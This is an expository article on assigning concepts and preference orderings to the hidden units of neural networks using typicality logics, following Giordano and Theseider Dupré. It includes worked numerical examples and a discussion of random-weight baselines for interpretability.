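# Assigning a Concept and a Preference Relation to Each Hidden Unit of a Deep Network

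## Background: hidden units, concepts and the logic of what is typical

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small computing elements, called units. Training adjusts the connections between the units until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. People choose what the inputs and outputs represent, such as pixels and the names of animals, but not what the units in between represent. Researchers try to work that out after training, often without success.

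In 2020 the computer scientists Laura Giordano and Daniele Theseider Dupré, of the Università del Piemonte Orientale in Italy, proposed treating every unit of a trained network as a concept in the logician's sense. Their method runs a collection of inputs through the network and records how strongly each one activates a given unit. These activations rank the inputs from the best example of that unit's concept to the worst. A statement of the form "typical Cs are Ds" is then either true or false of the network, and a program can check it. The proposal draws on two older bodies of research, on what units come to represent during training and on how to reason with rules that have exceptions.

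### What a unit computes

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. For a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the w's are the weights, b is the bias, φ is the activation function, and y is the unit's activation. A common choice for φ is the sigmoid, φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. Take a unit with two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and bias −0.5. The input (1, 0) gives a total of 1.5 and an activation of about 0.82. The activation is about 0.62 for (1, 1) and 0.18 for (0, 1).

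A unit is hidden when it is neither an input nor an output of the network. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) explained that the task specifies what the input and output units should do but not what the hidden units should do, so the training procedure has to determine when the hidden units should be active. They did not count the "feature analysers" of perceptrons, an earlier kind of network, as truly hidden, because engineers fixed the connections into them by hand and the analysers learned nothing. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), they wrote that a network with no hidden units has no internal representation and can use only the coding supplied by the outside world.

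### Hinton's family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees of identical shape, one with twelve English members and one with twelve Italians. Twelve relationships (father, mother, aunt, nephew and so on) yield 104 facts about these 24 people, such as that Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer. To ask who Colin's aunts are, Hinton switched on the input unit for Colin, one of 24, and the input unit for has-aunt, one of 12. The network answered correctly if it activated the output units for both aunts. The network had 30 hidden units between its inputs and outputs: six that received only the person, six that received only the relationship, a central layer of twelve, and a last layer of six.

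Each person had a separate input unit, so the input code gave no information about which people were alike. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, the network got all 100 right, with the correct output units above 0.8 and the rest below 0.2.

Hinton was interested in the six hidden units that received the person as input. Only one person's input unit is on at a time, so the weight on its connection to a hidden unit determines how that hidden unit responds to that person. Six small diagrams of the weights therefore showed how every unit responded to every person. Unit 1 mostly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 tracked generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate activation, and unit 6 tracked the branch of the family. None of these features was explicit in the examples. The network learned them because they make the regularities in family relationships easy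 to express.

None of the six units for people encoded sex. Hinton suggested that this was probably because every relationship term already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman), so the sex of the person asked about is redundant. One of the six units for relationships served only to predict the sex of the answer.

It is a good example, but it may make hidden units look easier to interpret than they usually are. Hinton reported no interpretation for units 3, 4 and 5. Training also shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update to make the weights easier to interpret. Without this step, 573 passes would have been enough to bring the error close to zero. Hinton held back only four facts to test the network, which got all four right in one run and three in another. Rumelhart and colleagues report four out of four for the same task.

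### A concept as a set, then as a graded set

Saying that activity in a unit means "this person is old" raises what Hinton called "awkward questions" about whether the network really understands what old means. Hinton avoided them by specifying only the set of people for whom the unit is active, and the later logic rests on this approach.

Here, a concept is a set of stimuli, where a stimulus is one complete input vector. The stimuli are drawn from a domain, the finite collection under study, such as all the images in a test set. A concept name is a symbol for that set. The name doesn't have to be descriptive, so C₁₇ works as well in the logic as Old.

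A hidden unit can stand for a well-defined set of inputs that has no common name. Rumelhart and colleagues trained another network to detect whether six binary inputs form a mirror-symmetric pattern, and two hidden units were enough. In each unit, inputs at equal distances from the middle have weights of equal size and opposite sign. The weighted inputs of a symmetric pattern therefore sum to zero, and a negative bias keeps the unit off. The two units have the same weights with the signs reversed, so an asymmetric pattern switches on exactly one of them and its mirror image switches on the other. Of the 64 possible patterns, 8 are symmetric and 56 are asymmetric, so each unit responds to 28. Together the units detect asymmetry, but the 28 patterns for either unit are hard to describe in a phrase, even though one can list them or work them out from the weights.

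Description logics, a family of formal languages for stating how categories relate, have a compact notation for such sets. C ⊑ D means that every C is a D. C ⊓ D is the set of things that are both C and D, C ⊔ D is the set of things that are C or D or both, and ¬C is everything in the domain outside C. So Penguin ⊑ Bird states that all penguins are birds, and Student ⊓ Employee is the set of employed students.

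Activations, however, are rarely exactly 0 or 1. In Hinton's network, the middle generation is represented by an activation halfway between the two. Hinton acknowledged in a footnote that units with intermediate activity are "more like fuzzy sets", but he avoided the term because the formal theory of fuzzy sets did not help his purpose. Thirty-four years later, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020) used that theory in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*. A fuzzy, or graded, concept gives each stimulus a degree of membership between 0 and 1. If a unit's activation stays within that range, the activation is the degree of membership.

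When membership comes in degrees, "and" needs a definition. If a stimulus belongs to C to degree a and to D to degree b, any rule that computes its degree of membership in C ⊓ D from a and b is called a combination function. Three such functions are standard, one of which is named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz.

| Combination function | Degree of "C and D" | a = 0.7, b = 0.6 | a = 0.5, b = 0.5 |
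|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(a, b) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Product | a × b | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.3 | 0 |

When all degrees are 0 or 1, the three versions of "and" agree with ordinary logic. In between, they can differ considerably. Suppose "not C" has degree 1 − a, a usual choice, and someone from the middle generation is old to degree 0.5. The minimum makes this person both old and not old to degree 0.5, while Łukasiewicz gives 0, as in ordinary logic. The matching versions of "or" are the maximum of a and b, a + b − ab, and min(1, a + b). For degrees of 0.7 and 0.6, these give 0.7, 0.88 and 1. Giordano and Theseider Dupré leave the choice open and ask only that it be fixed in advance.

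The inclusion C ⊑ D also has a degree, which is the lowest degree of "if C then D" over all stimuli in the domain. A single bad case is therefore enough to give the inclusion a low degree, and trained networks produce many such cases.

### "Birds normally fly"

Most people accept everyday rules like "birds fly" even though they know of exceptions like penguins. Classical logic does not allow for these exceptions because it is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. The standard account of reasoning without monotonicity is *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, 1990), which develops a family of logics for conclusions that new information can overturn.

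For example, someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they drop that conclusion but keep all their other beliefs, including that most birds fly, that penguins do not, and that Tweety is a bird.

The mechanism is an ordering. A preferential model consists of a set of possible states together with a relation that ranks some states as more normal than others. "If A, normally B" holds in the model when B is true in all the most normal states among those where A is true. For Tweety three states are enough:

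1. Tweety is a bird but no penguin, and flies.
2. Tweety is a penguin, and does not fly.
3. Tweety is a penguin, and flies.

We rank the states in that order, from most to least normal. Tweety is a bird in all of them and flies in state 1, the most normal, so birds normally fly. If we consider only the states where Tweety is a penguin, state 1 drops out and state 2 becomes the most normal. Tweety does not fly in state 2, so penguins normally do not fly. The ordering is the same in both cases, but learning that Tweety is a penguin rules out state 1.

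This reasoning still follows rules. Kraus and colleagues give up the rule that lets one chain conditionals freely, because penguins are normally birds and birds normally fly, yet penguins do not normally fly. They keep a restricted form of monotonicity, on which learning something one already expected never overturns a conclusion. If rain is expected tonight, and the horse Fireball should normally win tomorrow, then Fireball should normally win even if it rains tonight. They also proved that a set of conditionals obeys a short list of such rules exactly when it comes from some preferential model.

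"If A, normally B" means that the most typical As are Bs, not that the probability of B given A is above some threshold such as 90 per cent. Kraus and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold breaks some of their rules. One of these rules allows a plausible conclusion to be added to the premises with no loss of confidence, but two steps that each hold nine times in ten may together hold only about eight times in ten. In a neural network, a statement about the typical Cs concerns only the stimuli at the top of an ordering, possibly one out of thousands, so we cannot infer from it what share of all Cs behave the same way.

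In *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, Lehmann and Magidor single out models in which the ordering is ranked, meaning that every state has a level and any state on a better level is preferred to any state on a worse one. Any numerical score sorts things into such levels, with ties sharing a level. An activation is a numerical score, so each unit automatically gives a ranked ordering.

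A typicality operator, T, brings this idea into description logics. T(Bird) stands for the typical birds, those to which no other bird is preferred, and the typicality inclusion T(Bird) ⊑ Fly states that typical birds fly. *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2023) explains that what holds of the typical members of a concept need not hold of all its members. The inclusion therefore allows penguins to be birds that do not fly.

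### Why each concept needs its own ordering

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor used a single ordering for everything. Giordano and Theseider Dupré show why one ordering is not enough, using the example of Tom and Bob, who are both students and employees. Employees normally have a boss and are unlikely to be young or to attend classes, while students are normally young and attend classes. Neither Tom nor Bob is young. Tom attends classes and has no boss, while Bob has a boss and doesn't attend classes. Bob is therefore the more typical employee, and Tom is the more typical student, other things being equal.

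A single ordering must put Tom above Bob, Bob above Tom, or neither above the other, and each option is wrong for at least one of the two concepts. So each concept gets its own preference relation. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor took the word "preference" from earlier models by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a reasoner prefers one world to another if the first seems more normal. For a unit in a network, the preferred stimulus is the one that activates the unit more, and the word doesn't imply any desire.

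The drawback of separate orderings is that the logic needs a further rule for combining them. Whether typical employed students are young depends on both relations, and the two disagree about Tom and Bob.

The case for many orderings is, if anything, stronger for networks than for people. A photograph can be an excellent example of a horse and a poor example of a zebra, and a network that classifies animals assigns it a separate number for each.

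### Where the idea came from

*On a plausible concept-wise multipreference semantics and its relations with self-organising maps* (Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré, 2020) was the first paper to apply this treatment to a network. It used a self-organising map, a model that psychologists use to study how categories form. The map is a grid of units, each of which holds a list of numbers as long as the input. Unlike the units described above, these do not compute a weighted sum. When a stimulus arrives, the unit whose list is closest to it is the winner. Training moves the lists of the winner and its neighbours slightly closer to the stimulus, so that similar stimuli end up with winners in neighbouring parts of the grid.

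Valentina Gliozzi and Kim Plunkett had already used such maps to model how a learner extends a category to new cases. They divided the distance from the new stimulus to the category's nearest winning unit by the largest distance between any known member of the category and its own winning unit. A stimulus at distance 2 scores 0.5 in a loose category whose worst-fitting member lies at distance 4, and 2 in a tight category whose worst-fitting member lies at distance 1. Giordano and colleagues noticed that these scores define a preference relation for each category, in which lower scores are more typical. The training examples came with category labels, though, so the meaning of each concept was already known.

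In December 2020, Giordano and Theseider Dupré turned to multilayer perceptrons, the ordinary layered networks of weighted sums and activation functions. They assigned a concept to every unit, including hidden ones, and read each connection weight as the weight of a typicality inclusion, so that the network becomes a collection of rules with exceptions. *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré, 2021) presents the maps and the perceptrons as two cases of one method. The fullest treatment is *A preferential interpretation of MultiLayer Perceptrons in a conditional logic with typicality* (2024), a journal article by Alviano, Giordano, Theseider Dupré and three others, which uses the logic to verify properties of trained networks. *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2025) has since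 applied the logic outside neural networks, bringing several preference relations into a style of logic programming.

In their 2021 overview, Giordano and colleagues write that checking properties that involve hidden units "might be of interest", although the units' meaning is "usually unknown". As an example where the meaning is known, they take Hinton's family trees and propose testing whether the husband of an old person is normally old too: T(Old₁ ⊓ Husband) ⊑ Old₂, where Old₁ and Old₂ are hidden units for the two people. This example is weaker than it looks, because Hinton introduced the unit for old people as an illustration, before describing any training. The closest unit in the trained network was unit 2, which represented generation, and Hinton published no interpretations of the hidden units for the second person.

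So there are two questions, and success with one does not guarantee success with the other. The first is what exactly the assignment of concepts and orderings to units is, and what one can prove or check with it. The second is whether giving a hidden unit a concept name and an ordering of the stimuli helps anyone better understand why the network does what it does.

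## From a unit's activation to a concept and an ordering of inputs

Giving a hidden unit a concept and an ordering is a mechanical procedure, and nobody has to know beforehand what the unit responds to.

### The construction

Giordano and Theseider Dupré set out the assignment in 2020. It has four steps:

1. Choose a finite domain of stimuli. They use the input vectors that the network has met so far, in training and afterwards. A smaller collection, such as the test set, also works.
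2. Choose the units of interest, which can be input units, hidden units, output units or all of them.
3. Attach a concept name to each chosen unit, so that unit k gets the name Cₖ.
4. Run every stimulus through the network and record each chosen unit's activation. For the concept Cₖ, prefer x to x′ exactly when unit k has a higher activation on x than on x′.

In symbols, with yₖ(x) for the activation of unit k on stimulus x, the last step is:

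x <_Cₖ x′ if and only if yₖ(x) > yₖ(x′)

Logics of typicality use "smaller" to mean "more normal", so of two stimuli, the one with the larger activation is smaller in the ordering.

Some networks contain loops, so a unit's output feeds back into its own input and its activation changes over time. For these networks, Giordano and Theseider Dupré assume the activations settle to fixed values for each stimulus, and they use only the settled values.

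The result is a table with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit. A thousand units and ten thousand stimuli make ten million entries, but answering a question about two units requires only two columns. The table doesn't include the weights, so two networks with different weights get the same concepts and orderings if their units have the same activations on the chosen stimuli.

### Who belongs to the concept

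An ordering ranks the stimuli but does not determine which belong to the concept. Giordano and Theseider Dupré give two ways to decide this.

In the two-valued version, a stimulus x belongs to Cₖ exactly when yₖ(x) is not 0. One could also use a different threshold, for instance admitting only stimuli with an activation above 0.5. The set and the ordering are separate pieces of information here, because we can know that two stimuli are both members without knowing which is the better example.

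In the graded version, the degree to which x belongs to Cₖ is yₖ(x). These degrees determine the ordering, so it doesn't need to be specified separately. Giordano, Theseider Dupré and four co-authors use this version in the 2024 journal article and require every activation to lie between 0 and 1.

### Four stimuli and three units

In this example, the domain has four stimuli, a, b, c and d, and the network has two hidden units, H1 and H2, and one output unit, O. O adds the two hidden activations, with a weight of 1 on each and no bias, and applies a sigmoid to the sum.

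| Stimulus | H1 | H2 | H1 + H2 | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.769 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.777 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.786 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.574 |

From most to least preferred, the three orderings are:

- H1: a, b, c, d
- H2: c, b, a, d
- O: c, b, a, d

The sigmoid is increasing, so O ranks the stimuli by their totals. O has the same ordering as H2, although it gives H1 and H2 equal positive weights. H1 orders a, b and c the opposite way, but it falls by only 0.5 from a to c while H2 rises by 0.6, so H2 determines the order of the totals. From the three orderings alone, we might wrongly guess that H1 lowers O's output.

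The orderings also leave out the size of the gaps. c leads b by 0.45 on H2, and b leads a by less than 0.01 on O, but the orderings treat both leads alike. The graded version keeps these differences.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the concept H1 contains a and b, H2 contains only c, and O contains all four stimuli. With the "not 0" rule, each of the three concepts contains all four.

### What kind of ordering this is

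Each of these orderings has four properties that Lehmann and Magidor's ranked models require, and each property follows from the way numbers compare.

- The ordering is *irreflexive*: no stimulus ranks above itself.
- It is *transitive*: if a ranks above b, and b ranks above c, then a ranks above c.
- It is *modular*: if x ranks above y, then any third stimulus ranks below x, above y, or both.
- It is *well-founded*: there is no endless chain of better and better stimuli, so every non-empty collection has at least one best member.

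Modularity is the least obvious of these properties. Suppose we rank one person above another only if she is both taller and heavier. Ann is taller and heavier than Beth, so she ranks above her. Carol is heavier than Ann but shorter than Beth, so she ranks neither below Ann nor above Beth, which makes the ordering non-modular. An ordering by a single number, such as a unit's activation, is always modular. If x has a higher activation than y, then any third activation is either lower than that of x, or at least as high and therefore higher than that of y.

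Well-foundedness depends on the domain being finite. A sigmoid unit with a positive weight on an unbounded input has no best stimulus, because a larger input always brings the activation closer to 1 without reaching it. Among finitely many stimuli, at least one has the highest activation. The best members of a concept are its typical instances, and every statement of the form T(C) ⊑ D depends on them.

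### Where the definition gives odd results

The "not 0" rule fails for the sigmoid, a common activation function. A sigmoid's output can get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reaches it, so every stimulus belongs to every concept. In the example, H1 ⊑ H2 and H2 ⊑ H1 are then both true, as is every other inclusion between units in any network of sigmoids. Typicality inclusions such as "typical H1s are H2s" also become trivially true, whatever the orderings are, because everything is an H2.

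Graded membership avoids this problem. Under the Łukasiewicz reading, "if C then D" has degree min(1, 1 − x + y) when C has degree x and D has degree y. The degree of an inclusion over the whole domain is its lowest degree on any stimulus. For H1 ⊑ H2, this is 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4, on stimulus a. For the reverse inclusion, it is 0.5, on stimulus c. The main theorem in the 2020 paper by Giordano and Theseider Dupré assumes activations that never reach 0, the case in which the two-valued rule gives no information, but the theorem is unaffected because it concerns the graded version.

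Moving the membership threshold to 0.5 helps with H1 and H2 but not with O. Hidden activations above 0 always give O a positive total, and the sigmoid of a positive total is above 0.5, so the concept O contains every possible stimulus. If O is given a bias of −1.25, the totals for a, b, c and d become −0.05, 0, 0.05 and −0.95, and only c is still a member. The ordering is still c, b, a, d because the bias shifts every total by the same amount. More generally, any change to a unit's output that keeps larger values larger preserves the ordering, but it can completely change which stimuli belong to the concept.

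Other activation functions bring other problems:

- The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, puts out its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. It is often exactly 0, so the "not 0" rule makes sense for it. But its activations can exceed 1, and then they are not degrees of membership. One can divide them by the largest activation in the domain, which preserves the ordering but makes each degree depend on the other stimuli.
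- The hyperbolic tangent has values between −1 and 1. Under the "not 0" rule, a stimulus with activation −0.9 is in the concept and one with activation 0 is out, yet the ordering prefers the second. A non-member then ranks above a member. The 2024 article rules this out by requiring activations between 0 and 1.

#### A different domain

In a layered network, adding stimuli never changes how two existing ones compare, because the activation on a does not depend on whether c is also in the domain. It can still change who comes first, and whether two units agree. Add a fifth stimulus, e, with activations of 0.95 on H1 and 0.05 on H2. Its total is 1.0 and its activation on O is 0.731. The orderings are now:

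- H1: e, a, b, c, d
- H2: c, b, a, d, e
- O: c, b, a, e, d

The best example of H1 has changed from a to e, and H2 and O no longer have the same ordering. They agreed only on the four earlier stimuli. Using a real network's test set as the domain carries the same risk, since one unusual image can replace a unit's best example even if thousands of others did not.

#### Units that say something by being off

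The definition treats high activation as the meaningful signal. Suppose a unit is active for every photograph without a face and inactive for every photograph with one. Its ordering ranks landscapes and teapots above faces, although an engineer would probably call it a face detector.

The remedy within the logic is to look at ¬C instead of C. If "not C" has degree 1 − a, the degrees of ¬H1 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the ordering is d, c, b, a, the reverse of the original. In Gödel logic, however, "not C" has degree 1 if C has degree 0, and degree 0 otherwise, so all four stimuli belong to ¬H1 to degree 0 and the ordering disappears. The 2024 article uses Gödel's "and" and "or" in its experiments but replaces this negation with 1 − a. Even with a negation that reverses the ordering, someone first has to suspect that the unit's reversed ordering is worth examining.

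Reversing an ordering doesn't help when the interesting stimuli are in the middle, as they are in Rumelhart and colleagues' network for detecting mirror symmetry. On each of its two hidden units, the 8 symmetric patterns tie, with 28 asymmetric patterns above them and 28 below. The symmetric patterns therefore share places 29 to 36 in both orderings. Neither ordering singles them out, even though they are the only patterns that leave both units off.

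### Orderings from distance: the self-organising map

The earlier construction for self-organising maps avoids some of these problems because its orderings come from distances instead of activations. To form a concept for the category Horse, Giordano and colleagues collect the winning unit for each training stimulus in the category, which is the unit whose list of numbers is closest to that stimulus. A new stimulus's distance from Horse is its distance from the nearest of these winning units. The closer a stimulus is to Horse, the higher it ranks as a horse.

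Suppose that two units were the winning units for the known horses, and that a new stimulus lies at distance 3 from one and 5 from the other. Its distance from Horse is the smaller of these, 3. It counts as a horse if this distance is no greater than the largest distance between a known horse and its own winning unit. If that largest distance is 4, the new stimulus counts as a horse.

The first version of the construction ranked stimuli by relative distance, Gliozzi and Plunkett's ratio, which here is 3/4 = 0.75. Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré (2021) use plain distance in *A conditional, a fuzzy and a probabilistic interpretation of self-organising maps* and note that the two are equivalent. Dividing doesn't change the ranking within a category because the divisor is the same for every stimulus.

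It does matter for the graded version, where Giordano and colleagues take the degree of membership from the same psychological model, as e to the power of minus the relative distance. A stimulus at distance 0 belongs to degree 1, the new stimulus above to degree 0.47, and the worst-fitting known horse to degree 0.37. The two-valued rule therefore amounts to a cut-off at 0.37. Like a sigmoid, this degree never reaches 0, but the two-valued concept does not contain every stimulus, because the training examples set its boundary.

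| | Layered network | Self-organising map |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a concept | any unit, including hidden ones | each category in the training data |
| What ranks the stimuli | the unit's activation | closeness to the category's winning units |
| Two-valued membership | activation not 0, or above 0.5 | no farther away than the worst-fitting known member |
| Graded membership | the activation | e^(−relative distance) |
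| Top of the ordering | a stimulus from the domain, often a real input | the winning units' own lists of numbers, and any stimulus that matches one exactly |

The last row follows from an unusual choice of domain. Giordano and colleagues include the winning units' lists among the stimuli, since these lists have the same length as the inputs. Each list is at distance 0 from its category, so the most typical horse may be a list that training produced and that was never an input to the map.

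The more important difference is in the first row. A map with 100 units and four categories gets four concepts, all of which people chose before training, and its individual units get none. A layered network with 100 units can have 100 concepts, most of them without a description. Extending the method to hidden units allowed it to assign many more concepts, but removed the labels that had told people what each concept was about.

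### Is it trivial to have a concept?

Having a concept and a preference relation is no evidence that a unit learned anything in training, because any rule that gives each stimulus a number between 0 and 1 defines a graded concept and an ordering. The rule could use the brightness of an image's top left pixel, or even a random number attached to each file. A hidden unit in an untrained network with random weights gets a concept in the same way as a unit in a trained one.

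Self-organising maps avoid this only partly. In Giordano and colleagues' account of learning, every concept starts empty, and each training stimulus adds members and revises the ordering. Before training, then, the concept of a horse has no members. But if someone freezes the map's random initial weights and runs labelled examples of horses through it, some units will be the best match for them, and the category will have distances and an ordering too.

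Work on other methods for interpreting networks suggests that an untrained unit's ordering of inputs need not look like noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity using a standard analysis. The paper reports a similar exercise with a version of the language model BERT whose weights were entirely random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could partly predict this from the activations. The correlations are weak evidence because the analysis deliberately made no correction for the number of tests, and according to the paper they would probably not survive one. The classifier's success is harder to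 dismiss, because a random network still transforms its input into activations that carry information about it.

Larger experiments gave similar results. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with copies that had random weights. They used sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that re-express a model's activations as a much larger set of features, few of them active at once. A language model then described each feature in words, and the researchers tested how well the description identified text that activated the feature. In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores, especially the larger models. Both scored far higher than a control in which the input for every word was newly generated random noise.

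One difference was that the random models' features tended to respond to one or a few particular words or word fragments, while the trained models' features covered a wider variety in the later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may largely preserve structure already present in text. The features in their study are combinations of many units, so the result does not carry over directly to single hidden units, but it is still unsafe to assume that a sensible-looking ordering must come from training.

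The assignment supplies a language for describing units and is not meant as a discovery about them. A concept here is only a set or graded set of stimuli, so a unit can have one without understanding anything. Map coordinates are similar: every point on Earth has them, so having them doesn't make a town special, but we need them to say that one town lies north of another. Giordano and colleagues write that they aim only to capture how the network behaves after training, not to model learning, and they do not claim to know what most hidden units mean.

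This seems right as far as it goes, but it means the evidence has to come from particular statements. "H1 has a concept" is true of any unit, whereas "H1 ⊑ H2 holds to degree 0.9" could be false, and is false in the example above. In their journal article, Giordano, Theseider Dupré and their co-authors call checking such statements over a set of stimuli a "model agnostic" approach and count this in its favour. Because the approach also applies to untrained networks, a true statement is evidence of learning only if it would probably be false without training.

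*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes checking an analysis by also running it on a network with the same architecture but random weights, and comparing the results. This is straightforward for output units, because training ties each one to a known category, so the same statement about the same category can be checked in both networks. Hidden units are harder to compare because unit 17 of the random network does not correspond to unit 17 of the trained one, so the comparison has to be between whole populations of units.

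Suppose the domain contains equal numbers of images from ten classes, and that an untrained unit's top image is equally likely to come from any of them. Of 1,000 such units, about 100 will satisfy T(C) ⊑ Dog by chance, where Dog is the set of images labelled as dogs. Finding one hidden unit in a trained network whose typical instance is a dog therefore needs no explanation, but finding 400 out of 1,000 would. Real untrained units probably favour some classes over others, for instance those with brighter pictures, so one would have to measure the baseline instead of assuming it is 100.

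## Typical instances and combined concepts

A single unit's typical instances are the stimuli that activate it most. A compound such as "H1 and H2" may have no unit whose activations order the stimuli, so someone has to define an ordering, and different definitions lead to different typical instances.

### The typicality operator

A stimulus is a typical instance of C if it belongs to C to a degree above 0 and no other stimulus in C ranks above it. T(C) is the concept that contains these typical instances. When Giordano and Theseider Dupré introduced graded concepts for networks in 2020, they kept T(C) *crisp*: a stimulus belongs to it to degree 1 if it is typical and to degree 0 if it isn't. In the 2024 article, they and their co-authors made T(C) graded as well:

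T(C)(x) = C(x) if x is a typical instance of C, and 0 otherwise

In the example with four stimuli, the only typical instance of H1 is stimulus a, which has activations of 0.9 on H1 and 0.3 on H2. It belongs to T(H1) to degree 1 in the crisp version and 0.9 in the graded version.

The degree of T(C) ⊑ D is the lowest degree of "if T(C) then D" on any stimulus. Stimuli that are not typical can't lower it, because an "if" statement has degree 1 whenever its first part has degree 0. For typical stimuli, the degree depends on the definition of "if", which differs among the three standard logics. Gödel logic is the one that uses the minimum for "and".

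| Logic | "If x then y" | T(H1) ⊑ H2, crisp | T(H1) ⊑ H2, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Product | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y/x | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With the crisp operator, all three logics give the same answer, which is the lowest degree of D among the typical instances of C.

Typicality allows for exceptions by excluding poor examples. In Gödel logic, H2 ⊑ H1 has degree 0.1 because of d, which belongs to H2 only to degree 0.2 and to H1 to degree 0.1. T(H2) ⊑ H1 depends only on c and has degree 0.4.

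The graded operator has a drawback when a unit hardly responds to anything. If a unit's highest activation on the domain is 0.1, its best stimulus belongs to T(C) only to degree 0.1, and in Gödel logic T(C) ⊑ D has degree 1 for every D that reaches 0.1 on that stimulus. The crisp operator would give D's own degree there, which could be as low as 0.1. Users of the graded version should therefore also check the unit's highest activation.

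#### One stimulus at the top

Stimuli rarely share the highest activation when activations have many decimal places, so T(C) often contains a single stimulus, even in a domain of thousands. The degree of T(C) ⊑ D then depends on that stimulus alone. For example, adding the stimulus e from the previous section, which has the highest activation on H1 but only 0.05 on H2, lowers the degree of T(H1) ⊑ H2 in Gödel logic from 0.3 to 0.05. If a unit responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of stimulus, its top stimulus represents only one of those kinds.

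Rounding creates ties, so T(C) can describe a group of stimuli instead of a single one, and the size of the group depends on the number of rounding steps. In an experiment on recognising emotions, Giordano and Theseider Dupré rounded all degrees to the nearest fifth, which gave 255 typical instances of happiness among 1,194 test images. With five steps, every stimulus with a degree above 0.9 rounds to 1 and ties for the highest. Stimuli a and b, with activations of 0.9 and 0.8 on H1, both get a degree of 0.8, so both are typical of H1.

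### Two ways to order a compound

#### Merging the orderings

For their two-valued version, Giordano and Theseider Dupré merge the orderings of all the chosen concepts into one global ordering. Under the Pareto rule they use, x beats y if x is at least as good as y for every concept and better for at least one. T(C) contains the members of C that no other member beats, whether C is a single unit's concept or a compound one.

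In the four-stimulus example, a, b and c all beat d. None of these three beats another, because in any pair, the one that is better on H1 is worse on H2. So a, b and c are all typical instances of "H1 and H2" if every stimulus with an activation above 0 counts as a member. They are also all typical instances of H1 alone, even though c's activation on H1 is less than half of a's.

This defeats much of the purpose of separate orderings. Tom is the more typical student and Bob the more typical employee, so neither ranks above the other in the merged ordering. If they are the only two students in the domain, Bob counts as a typical student despite having no classes. Giordano and Theseider Dupré mention a refinement of the Pareto rule from their earlier work that accounts for some concepts being more specific than others, as PhD student is more specific than student. It doesn't help with Tom and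 Bob, because neither student nor employee is a special case of the other.

The problem gets worse as the number of units grows, because one stimulus is preferred to another only if it ranks at least as high on every unit. If 50 units ranked 10,000 stimuli independently, the chance that even one stimulus would be preferred to another would be less than one in ten million. Every member of C would then be typical, and T(C) ⊑ D would mean the same as C ⊑ D, allowing no exceptions. Real units are correlated, so the effect should be weaker, but it is a good reason to merge only a few orderings at a time. Computation is another reason, since 10,000 stimuli make about 50 million pairs to compare.

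#### Combining the degrees

In the graded version, a combination function gives each stimulus a degree of membership in "H1 and H2". These degrees order the stimuli, just as activations do for a single unit, so no merging is necessary.

| Stimulus | H1 | H2 | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.3 |
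| d | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 |

The typical instance of "H1 and H2" is b under the minimum and c under Łukasiewicz, while b and c tie under the product. b ranks first under the minimum because neither of its activations is very low, and c ranks first under Łukasiewicz because its activations have the highest sum.

No combination function can make the stimulus a the sole most typical instance. Such a function must give the same result when its two inputs swap places, and raising an input must never lower the result. Ignoring order, a has degrees 0.9 and 0.3 and c has degrees 0.9 and 0.4, so a can at best tie with c. This argument assumes that 0.9 on H1 means the same as 0.9 on H2. The Pareto rule doesn't need that assumption, and it keeps a among the typical instances.

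The assumption is hard to justify for ReLU units. We can halve the weights and bias going into such a unit, which halves its activation, and double its outgoing weights without changing the network's outputs. If we do this to H2, the result under the minimum changes from b to c, and the result under Łukasiewicz changes from c to a. Under the product, b and c still tie, since halving one unit's activations halves all the products.

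The network's weights do not settle which "and" to use. The output unit O adds H1 and H2 and ranks c first, as the Łukasiewicz "and" does. But a second output unit with a weight of 2 on H1 and 1 on H2 would rank a first, and the same network could contain both. Each unit combines its inputs in its own way, whereas the logic uses one "and" for every pair of concepts. The typical instance of a compound therefore depends partly on which "and" the analyst chooses. Any result about compounds should be reported with that choice, and it is worth checking whether the result holds under a different one.

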